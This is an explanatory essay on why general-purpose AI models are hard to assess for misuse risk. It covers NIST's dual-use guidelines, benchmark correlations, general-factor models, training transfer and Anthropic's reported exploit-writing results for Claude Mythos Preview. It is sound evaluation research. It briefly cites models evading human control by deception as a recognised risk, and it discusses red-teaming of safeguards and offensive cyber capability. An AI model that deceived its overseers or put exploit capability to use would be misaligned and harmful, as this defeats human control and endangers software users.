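# Why capability transfer and adversarial misuse make AI models hard to assess

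## What is a capability assessment, and why does it depend on a list of tasks?

A capability assessment is a judgement of what people could do with an artificial intelligence (AI) model, especially what harm they could do. AI companies assess their models before releasing them, and so do government institutes in the US and Britain. Most of the evidence comes from tests. Assessors choose tasks, run the model on them, and use the results to judge uses they have not tested. Capability here means what a model can do under favourable conditions, which may be much more than it usually does, partly because it may refuse some requests.

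The models discussed here are general-purpose. A large neural network is essentially a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer tunes these numbers until the network predicts text and other data from a wide range of subjects. The same network can then draft a contract, repair a program or explain a chemical reaction, and nobody lists all its uses beforehand.

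Developers usually keep shaping a model after that. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to fit the model to a particular job or adjust its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it act in steps and use tools such as a web browser or command line. A model and its scaffold together make up an agent, roughly as the US government guide *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines the term. Some developers publish the model's weights ("open weights"), so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

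Standard testing methods include benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and look for flaws in a system. They often target safeguards, which are measures that hinder misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests or monitoring accounts. Red-teaming of safeguards measures how hard it is to misuse a model's capabilities, whereas capability tests measure what the model can do.

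Most of the abilities that worry assessors are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help people patch it or break into it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of its data, without labels from people), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading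 human control by deception. A model that meets the definition counts even if it has safeguards. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but draft guidelines that a US government institute had published five days earlier still use its definition.

### How an assessment runs

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, wrote the guidelines, which are numbered NIST AI 800-1. The first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July of that year, and a longer draft with the same title (2025) followed in January. Both are voluntary. The 2025 draft has an appendix on cyber misuse, which is a good example because testers can stage realistic computer break-ins without hurting anyone.

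Under this plan, an assessment starts before training, with a list of threat profiles. A threat profile describes an actor, a harm the actor wants to cause, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the points in the chain where a model would help. One ability can require several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state agency would do different things with a model that finds software flaws. No developer can write a profile for every hacker, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests grouping them by motive and sophistication. For instance, one profile could cover groups that use zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about), and another could cover groups that rely on off-the-shelf tools. Even at this stage, developers have to judge which groups to include, which goals to attribute to them and when the list is long enough, and the institute asks them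 to record how they reached that last decision.

The next part of the institute's scheme covers the capabilities of concern. A model could increase the harm from cyberattacks through automation (the same attackers carry out more attacks), attainment (more of their attacks succeed) or accessibility (more people are able to attack). In the appendix's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time on each operation. Each operation then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in a fixed period. If these attacks used to do harm B in a year, they now do 1.25B, and the model adds a risk of 0.25B. This assumes perfect efficiency and a linear relationship. The true figure could be lower, because each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, or higher, because attacks that take less time may tempt more people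 to try. The institute mentions both corrections but leaves the assessor to estimate their size.

"Finding software flaws" is too vague to test. It covers common flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip database commands into a web form, as well as flaws in operating systems and firewalls, which are far harder to find and worth far more. The reliability an attacker needs also varies. A model can fail many times if the attacker has a private copy of the target, but an attack on a closely monitored network may have to work the first time. The assessor has to specify what levels of difficulty and reliability would count as dangerous.

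The testers then need tasks they can run. When a harmful activity is too dangerous, costly or vague to test directly, they use a proxy task instead. In an appendix on measurement, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes how closely a proxy can match the harmful activity. The closest is an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. The next closest are harmless variants of the dangerous task, single steps of it, and tasks that experts believe need similar skills. The most distant are tasks whose only relation to the harmful one is that experts consider them much easier.

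Cyber testers have relied heavily on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzles require some of the same skills as real attacks, but they are smaller and simpler than real software and are designed to be solvable and fun. The institute therefore warns against converting puzzle scores directly into estimates of real-world ability. It recommends using them for comparisons, either with models already in public use or with the time human experts take. Even a comparison depends on a judgment about how alike two tasks are, and the institute advises getting that judgment from several independent experts.

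A model passes a puzzle if it submits the flag within a certain number of messages, but its score over a whole set of puzzles also depends on how hard the testers worked to get good results from it. They can improve the prompts, choose a better scaffold, supply a debugger, fine-tune the model, or let it try each puzzle many times and keep the best attempt. This work is called elicitation. The institute advises testers to do it on a separate set of practice tasks, so that they do not tune the scaffold to the tasks they are about to score. Scores can also come out too high because players post solutions to old competition puzzles online, and the model may have seen them in training. The final percentage therefore depends on the testers' decisions about money, tools and number of attempts, and on their guess at how much better other people will do with the model once they have it.

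A score also needs a threshold for how much is too much. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, weighing the model's benefits against its risks. In January 2025 it replaced this with looser advice to match each expected capability to suitable safeguards and consider the risk in light of their own tolerance for it. Large AI companies do publish thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of members' practice from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a typical one: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because this threshold describes a real-world event, someone has to decide which benchmark score, from 0 to 100, corresponds to it.

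The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to bridge that gap. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model consistently scores lower, assessors infer that it is acceptable too. Failing that, they can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack (laboratory technique is the forum's example), and test whether the model supplies it. When no bottleneck seems to be left, they can have novices simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model to measure its uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than with the other resources available to them. Developers often combine these methods or run them side by side.

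The last step is deciding whether and how to release the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, leave a margin of safety for what attackers will learn later, and modify or delay the release if they cannot manage that risk. The size of the margin is also a judgement, and the institute suggests a larger one where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. A developer whose model is very good at finding flaws might give verified defenders access first, so that they can patch some of the flaws before attackers get the same help. The institute cautions, however, that organisations are slow to patch and that many old systems can no longer receive patches. Releasing a model's weights openly is close to irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

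The procedure depends on a list of tasks because a test needs a definite task and a rule for success, and the question "Could this model help someone do harm?" includes neither. Assessors therefore break the question into threat profiles, derive capabilities from the profiles, and derive tasks from the capabilities. A misuse without a profile gets no task and no score. To address gaps, the institute suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model, adding profiles as research reveals new misuses, and monitoring what users do after release. These measures lengthen the list, but the scores available when a decision is made cover only the tasks assessors had thought of by then.

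### The difficulties in the two drafts

The institute acknowledged the weak points. Each draft lists seven challenges, three of which bear directly on the use of known tasks.

One difficulty is the breadth of a model's possible uses. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that people can often apply foundation models in many domains, "including domains not explicitly considered by the developer", which makes misuse hard to anticipate and measure. In January 2025 it changed the heading from "broadly applicable" to "general purpose" and added that people also build models into a variety of other systems, some of which the developer did not consider either. A developer who foresaw every domain where people might use a model could still fail to foresee the software and tools that someone would connect to it.

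Another difficulty is inferring how a model will perform on one task from how it performs on another. The institute's July 2024 draft put this under the heading "Capabilities do not clearly translate across domains". The January 2025 draft changed the heading to "Results from misuse risk measurement may not generalize to real-world situations", which emphasizes the difference between tests and real-world use rather than the difference between domains. The text underneath hardly changed, and says that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence of performance on another, even when the two appear related. Both drafts illustrate this with a false alarm, in which inexpensive benchmarks suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests fail to confirm. The same reasoning implies that tests could miss a real danger, but the list gives no example of that. The institute comes closer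 to one in the cyber appendix, where it notes that skill at finding errors in how a program manages memory may be weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in the systems that control logins and permissions, and vice versa.

The remaining difficulty is that evaluators may not be able to imitate a real attacker. In July 2024 the institute observed that malicious actors may spend more time than evaluators do, or may have infrastructure and niche expertise that evaluators lack. In January 2025 it wrote instead that testing organisations may not have the capacity to simulate an attacker's resources. Both versions add that a faithful imitation can be too dangerous or unethical, since it might mean making a volatile substance or harming real people. The cyber appendix adds that after release, attackers and security researchers everywhere start adapting the model to new jobs, which no evaluation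 with a deadline can reproduce.

The other revisions partly address the opposite problem, that an assessment can overstate a danger as well as miss one. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a notice that accompanied the January 2025 draft, reports comments from more than 70 experts and a stronger emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. The challenge about the unclear relation between measured capability and actual harm moved from fourth place in July 2024 to second, under the heading "Models are only one element of misuse risk". Causing harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them.

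NIST AI 800-1 does not appear to have a final version. In early December 2026, the January 2025 draft was still its latest entry on NIST's list of updates. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its newer drafts each cover a single method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about uplift. "SI", short for super intelligence, is the center's new term for AI.

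### The argument against relying on known tasks

A general-purpose model may have skills that nobody has tested. People who misuse it choose both the use and the method, and may choose ones its developer never considered. Results on known tasks therefore do not fully show what people could use the model for.

The first two challenges in the July 2024 draft are that models apply across many domains and that capabilities do not clearly translate across domains. Both can be true, because the first is about the range of fields where a model is useful and the second is about whether its level in one field predicts its level in another. Imagine a model that scores 90% on chemistry questions, 60% on contract law and 25% on working out why a laboratory procedure failed. People could find a use for it in all three fields, but anyone who used its chemistry score to predict its laboratory work would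 be misled.

General-purpose models are hard to assess because they work in many fields and their performance in one field doesn't translate perfectly to others. Testers could examine a narrow model's one field directly, and if performance did translate perfectly, one good test would give a broad model's level everywhere. General-purpose models fall somewhere between these cases. How much their breadth complicates assessment depends on how closely scores in different fields are correlated, which researchers can measure.

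## Do scores on different tasks rise together?

Scores on different tasks mostly rise together. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and science questions too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks (15, according to the description of the method) was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so it made surprisingly little difference whether two benchmarks covered the same subject.

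When scores on different tasks rise together, an assessor who has tested a model on only some of the tasks could use those scores to estimate the rest. The more closely the scores move together, the more accurate the estimate will be. Whether this method also works for a harmful skill depends on why the scores move together.

### Predicting a score from a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities ("factors") that could explain the correlations among many tests. Researchers who apply it to AI treat benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers.

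They first standardise the scores. From each model's score on a benchmark they subtract the average over all models, then divide by the standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The simplest model then has one general factor:

standardised score = loading × general factor + residual

The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the general factor. The residual is everything peculiar to one model on one benchmark, such as a special skill, extra training on that kind of question, or luck. Since the score and the factor both have variance 1, the residual has variance 1 − loading². Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.85 will correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is about what Epoch AI found for a typical pair.

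If a model's general factor is two standard deviations above average, its predicted score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, with a loading of 0.85, is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 standard deviations above average. The residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7225) = 0.53. If it follows a normal distribution, the actual score should fall within 1.96 × 0.53 ≈ 1.0 of the prediction 95% of the time, which gives a range of 0.7 to 2.7. A score of 0.7 would barely put the model in the top quarter, while 2.7 would put it above more than 99% of models. The assessor can therefore be fairly sure that the model is better than average at the untested skill, but can't tell whether it is good or exceptional.

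Even that is optimistic, because assessors cannot observe the general factor directly and have to estimate it from scores, which adds error. Worse, they do not know the loading of an untested skill, because estimating it requires scores on that skill from many models. The table gives the 95% range for an untested skill under three possible loadings.

| Loading of the untested skill | Model two standard deviations above average | Average model |
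|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.7 to 2.7 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| 0.60 | −0.4 to 2.8 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| 0.30 | −1.3 to 2.5 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

The top of the strong model's range hardly depends on the loading, so an assessor concerned about the worst case has reason to worry in all three rows. But the top of the average model's range nearly doubles as the loading falls from 0.85 to 0.30, so an unimpressive general score is reassuring about an untested skill only if that skill is closely tied to the general factor.

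### How dominant is the general factor?

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain models' scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor. It accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), and its correlation with the number of parameters in a model was about 0.6. The disagreement comes partly from the statistical rule that researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors. It also comes partly from each study sampling a different population of models, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out.

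*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that scores on 12 benchmarks were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with tools. The scores came from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026, and Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the data. The data covered 421 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting, but Zhu ran every hypothesis test on the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A comparison with random data of the same shape supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

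Some of this dominance arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order, and enough pairs like that will produce a high correlation between any two benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. A general factor remains after both corrections, but an assessor comparing models released in the same month should expect scores to agree less than the headline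 correlations suggest.

Zhu also tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. On the four work-like benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. This small gain was statistically clear under linear methods, which fitted best, but it reversed under methods built on decision trees. So one index captures most of what can be predicted, but it probably misses some further structure.

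The typical error of the single index was 0.47 standard deviations, which implies a 95% band of roughly ±0.9. That is close to the ±1.0 in the worked example, so the example is realistic for a benchmark that resembles the others on the leaderboard. But whenever Zhu hid a benchmark, similar ones remained. When the hidden benchmark was one of the four work-like ones, the other three could still be used to predict it. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. That test would also be closer to the situation of an assessor facing an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

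The same limit applies to a much larger study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, yet two numbers per model were enough to predict hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. With a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error on the rest fell to 3.93 points. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports a similar redundancy among 114 benchmarks run on 118 models.

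These results are impressive, and developers who want to save money on testing should take them seriously, but they are less reassuring about safety. The median error is 4.6 points, so half the errors are larger, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a few are very large. Their table also includes a benchmark only if it has scores from at least eight models. The method fills gaps in existing columns, so it cannot cover a misuse that nobody has thought of.

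### Pairs of skills that barely correlate

An average correlation can hide pairs of tasks whose scores are only weakly related. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, but a task about sports and a logic puzzle called "Web of lies" correlated at only 0.11. With thousands of models in the sample, that low figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

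Kearns then removed the part of each score that model size predicts. The average correlation dropped to 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. Kearns concludes that the general factor, which carried 72% of the shared variance in a standard analysis, is mostly a stand-in for size. This slightly overstates the results. The single dominant factor also split into several (with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance) when the analysis left out size and only replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The average correlation of 0.48 that remained after allowing for size is also still substantial.

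Krakauer reports an even lower figure. Among 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The correlation is probably not this low in general, so a knowledge test may still help predict programming skill. Few of the 39 models had scores on both tests, and those few were all fairly recent because MMLU-Pro did not exist for the early models. Their HumanEval scores were probably close together near the top, which would weaken any correlation with MMLU-Pro.

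Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first dimension explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers started to sell models trained specifically for reasoning. The idea is plausible, but the second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm it.

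### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a public scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It has to deal with a problem that the straight-line model ignores. Benchmark scores stop at 0% and 100%, so a very hard test cannot separate a bad model from a terrible one, and a saturated test (one on which the best models are all near the maximum) cannot separate the best from the merely good. As Epoch AI explains the method, each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and another for slope, which is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Leaving aside the points a model could get by guessing, the curve is

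expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, one 30 points above should score 95%, and one 40 points above should score 98%. The last two models' scores are so close that comparing them requires a harder benchmark.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The index can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, because other models share benchmarks with each of them. It draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and a model needs scores on at least four. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes the scale for every other score.

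Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says it is over-simplified to assume that a single number can measure capability. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can be well ahead of its overall ECI on one of them. The benchmarks that make up the general index have a median correlation with it of 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46. A skill that the index leaves out could correlate with it just as weakly.

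### Two explanations for the same correlations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

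In AI, skill at one task has sometimes come with skill at others and sometimes not. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of web text started beating specialised systems on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores alone, however many are collected, cannot show whether skills rise together because training on one improves the others or because some developers spend more on all of them. Suppose training on mathematics does nothing for chemistry, and vice versa, but rich developers spend heavily on both and poor developers spend little on either. Each standardised score is then 0.85 × the developer's spending + a residual. This is the earlier one-factor equation with "spending" in place of "general factor", and it gives the same correlation of 0.72 between any two skills.

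If a developer put all its money into mathematics, its model's chemistry score would rise in the deep world, where tasks draw on a shared ability, and stay the same in the contingent world, where scores rise together because developers invest in every task. Leaderboards don't include this comparison because they list finished models, each with one training history. Correcting for size or release date doesn't supply it either, because a bigger or newer model may have more of some underlying ability, or its developer may have had more money and data for everything.

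Psychologists have had a version of this argument for over a century. Krakauer recalls that Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman in 1916 by showing that test scores correlate positively even without a general ability if different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. For AI, this suggests a possibility between the two worlds Epoch AI describes, in which training on one task helps with another to the extent that both draw on the same small abilities.

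### What "Claudiness" suggests

Epoch AI looked for patterns beyond the general dimension using principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the main benchmarks. The second captured barely more variance than it would have in random data. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

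Epoch AI takes this as some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had apparently invested less. If a single ability determined performance on every task, the work on coding should have improved their mathematics too. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI admits, because a company's models can be better at the tasks it focuses on even if most of their ability is shared across tasks.

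The second component may not be stable, either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found one with four Claude models among its top five and competition mathematics at the opposite end, which fits a contrast between agentic tasks and mathematics. But the other model in the top five was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and benchmarks that involve searching the web as an agent were at the same end as mathematics.

Open models provide better evidence that developers can change skills separately. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the separate factors behaved differently. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the score specific to an instruction-following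 test, and apparently worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. The first difference was very consistent across the analyses, the second much less so. Different people chose which models to tune, so the tuning may not have caused these differences. Still, the results suggest that individual skills can change separately even when there is a strong general factor.

### What each world means for an assessor

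In the deep world, assessors can use a general index to anticipate skills that nobody has tested. If a new model's ECI is well above every earlier model's, the assessor should expect it to be better at harmful tasks too, including ones the developer never trained it for and does not know about. A low index would be good evidence of safety. A developer would also find it hard to build a model that is excellent at legitimate work but poor at its harmful counterpart.

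The contingent world, where a skill improves mainly when developers work on it, is safer in one respect. Few customers pay for help with planning an attack, so that skill would lag behind the index, and an assessor who relied on the index would raise false alarms. But companies willingly pay to find flaws in software, so that skill could improve quickly in either world. A low index would also not show that a model is safe, since someone could train a weak model to be very good at one dangerous task. The assessor would most need to know what the developer trained the model to do, which a table of scores does not show.

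An assessor who wrongly believes that skills on different tasks are deeply linked wastes effort on false alarms and may overlook a specialised model. One who wrongly believes that the links are contingent will not look for dangerous skills that emerge with general progress. On present evidence, the second mistake is harder to excuse, because scores on different tasks do correlate and nobody has shown that harmful tasks are an exception.

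An assessor cannot assume that skills that go together in people also go together in models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tried to put humans and models on one scale and found that it did not work. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and are near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A version of the index with four skills predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one. The choice of those four is uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the analysis produced a stable answer only after the lab added assumptions about which humans and models should be better. The raw scores also show the mismatch. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, human experts got 43% and the best model got 81%. A person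 with the model's score would probably be a formidable chemist, but that conclusion is much less safe for the model.

Epoch AI proposes finding out which world is closer to ours by taking a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models have not seen it in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also get more attention, which creates a selection effect.

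Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came fairly close to running this test. In the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, they found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the deep world would predict. But scores on one part, an image puzzle about finding the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. If the true figure is that low, the general index is almost useless for predicting this skill. With only ten models, though, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

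Testing more models would narrow that range, but those models would also have been trained already, in ways we don't know. The direct way to tell the two possibilities apart is to train one model further on a single kind of task and measure how its scores on the other kinds change.

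## Can training for harmless work produce a dangerous skill?

Training a model on one kind of task often makes it better at some other kinds and leaves it no better, or slightly worse, at the rest. Researchers call this improvement on other tasks "transfer." In 2025 several groups looked for transfer by training small open models on one subject and testing them on others, all using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. None of these experiments tested a harmful skill, but they give some idea of which skills improve together.

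### Training on one subject and testing on others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, first compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had started from. Models with extra training in mathematics, programming or both scored an average of 11.08 percentage points higher on mathematics and 5.82 higher on programming, but 0.27 lower on knowledge-heavy questions in fields such as law, finance and medicine. This comparison can't show what caused the differences, because the developers used different data and methods. Results also varied widely between models. Three sizes of one coding model went through the same kind of training, but their scores outside programming changed by +2.55 points for the smallest, −23.31 for the middle one and +24.34 for the largest. Some of the starting scores also look odd. One model got 3.26% on a medical test whose answers are yes,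 no or maybe, where guessing would get about a third. That score probably reflects how the model laid out its answers more than its knowledge of medicine.

In the second half of the study, a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy reasoning. No copy improved significantly on the other two areas taken together, and the mathematics and programming copies got worse on them. But the mathematics copy improved at programming, and the knowledge copy improved at mathematics, although it got worse at the knowledge questions it was trained on. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a different model with 3 billion parameters, that model gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 on everything else. The second gain was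 small but statistically significant, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and six areas with 3,000 training examples each. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose noticeably when the model trained on other areas. Scores in logic puzzles, "simulation" (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables hardly moved unless the model trained on those tasks. The pattern was much the same for both model sizes. Training in other areas improved scores on easy programming tests, helped much less on hard ones, and made almost no difference on the hardest tasks of all. The researchers kept the version from each run with the best average over all the tests, which probably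 makes transfer look slightly stronger than it is.

The researchers' explanation is that mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that models learn from first. The model already has much of the knowledge, and later training on almost any reasoning task helps bring it out. Logic puzzles are rarer in that text, so the model has less relevant knowledge to bring out. One way to check this is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one once both had 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On a logic puzzle, the trained model could solve problems that the original could not. The 32-billion-parameter results fit this explanation less well, because the trained model stayed ahead on mathematics too.

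Transfer can also be large. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate endless new puzzles, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic puzzles, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%, and its geometry score rose by 22.3 points from less than 1%. Training on games produced little progress at games but raised the algebra score by 21.8 points. However, training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on abstract pattern puzzles, and training on logic slightly lowered scores on games. Some of the geometry gain may also have come from learning to set out answers properly, which can sharply raise a score that starts near zero.

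Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, found that models can apply working habits to subjects that were not in their training. They trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs, then tested them on science and other general questions. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% on those questions. Giving it the programming tool without any training lowered its score to 46.6%, while the model that had practised with the tool on mathematics averaged 62.0%. The mathematics problems had presumably taught it very little science, but it had learned when to write a program, how to read the result and when to stop.

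### When transfer happens

Transfer seems most likely when two tasks share steps or working habits, the model already has the relevant knowledge from earlier training, and the new task is not much harder than what it can already do. This seems closer to Thomson's overlapping sets of small abilities than to Epoch AI's deep or contingent world.

If that is right, training for ordinary programming should help more with breaking into software than with, say, laboratory work. An attacker reads code, guesses where it might fail, runs it, looks at the result and tries again, and a programmer fixing a bug does nearly the same. Models can also learn from a great deal of public writing about software security. The finding that the hardest tasks gained least points the other way, since writing a working attack on a modern web browser is very hard. But a task that is out of reach for a model with 7 billion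 parameters may be only moderately hard for a leading one.

These results may not carry over to leading models, mainly because the largest model in the four studies had 32 billion parameters and most runs trained on one subject at a time, whereas developers usually train on a broad mixture. Cheng and colleagues did try a mixture of all six areas, and it generally worked at least as well as training on the target area alone.

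### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at attacking software that it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, for defensive work. The company's own account of its tests, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), says that Anthropic did not "explicitly train" the model for these abilities. It attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

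Attacking software takes at least two skills: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost useless at writing exploits. When Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox 147, which have since been repaired, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

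The system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, describes the formal version of this test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes come from those trials, as seems likely, the success rate was about 72%. Two other facts in the card make the jump look smaller. First, the test left out the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines any code an attacker manages to run) and its other outer defences, so these attacks would not have worked against an ordinary user. Second, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Across the original test and a second one without those two flaws, Mythos Preview used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used only one, unreliably. That is still a clear improvement, but it looks much smaller than 181 successes against 2.

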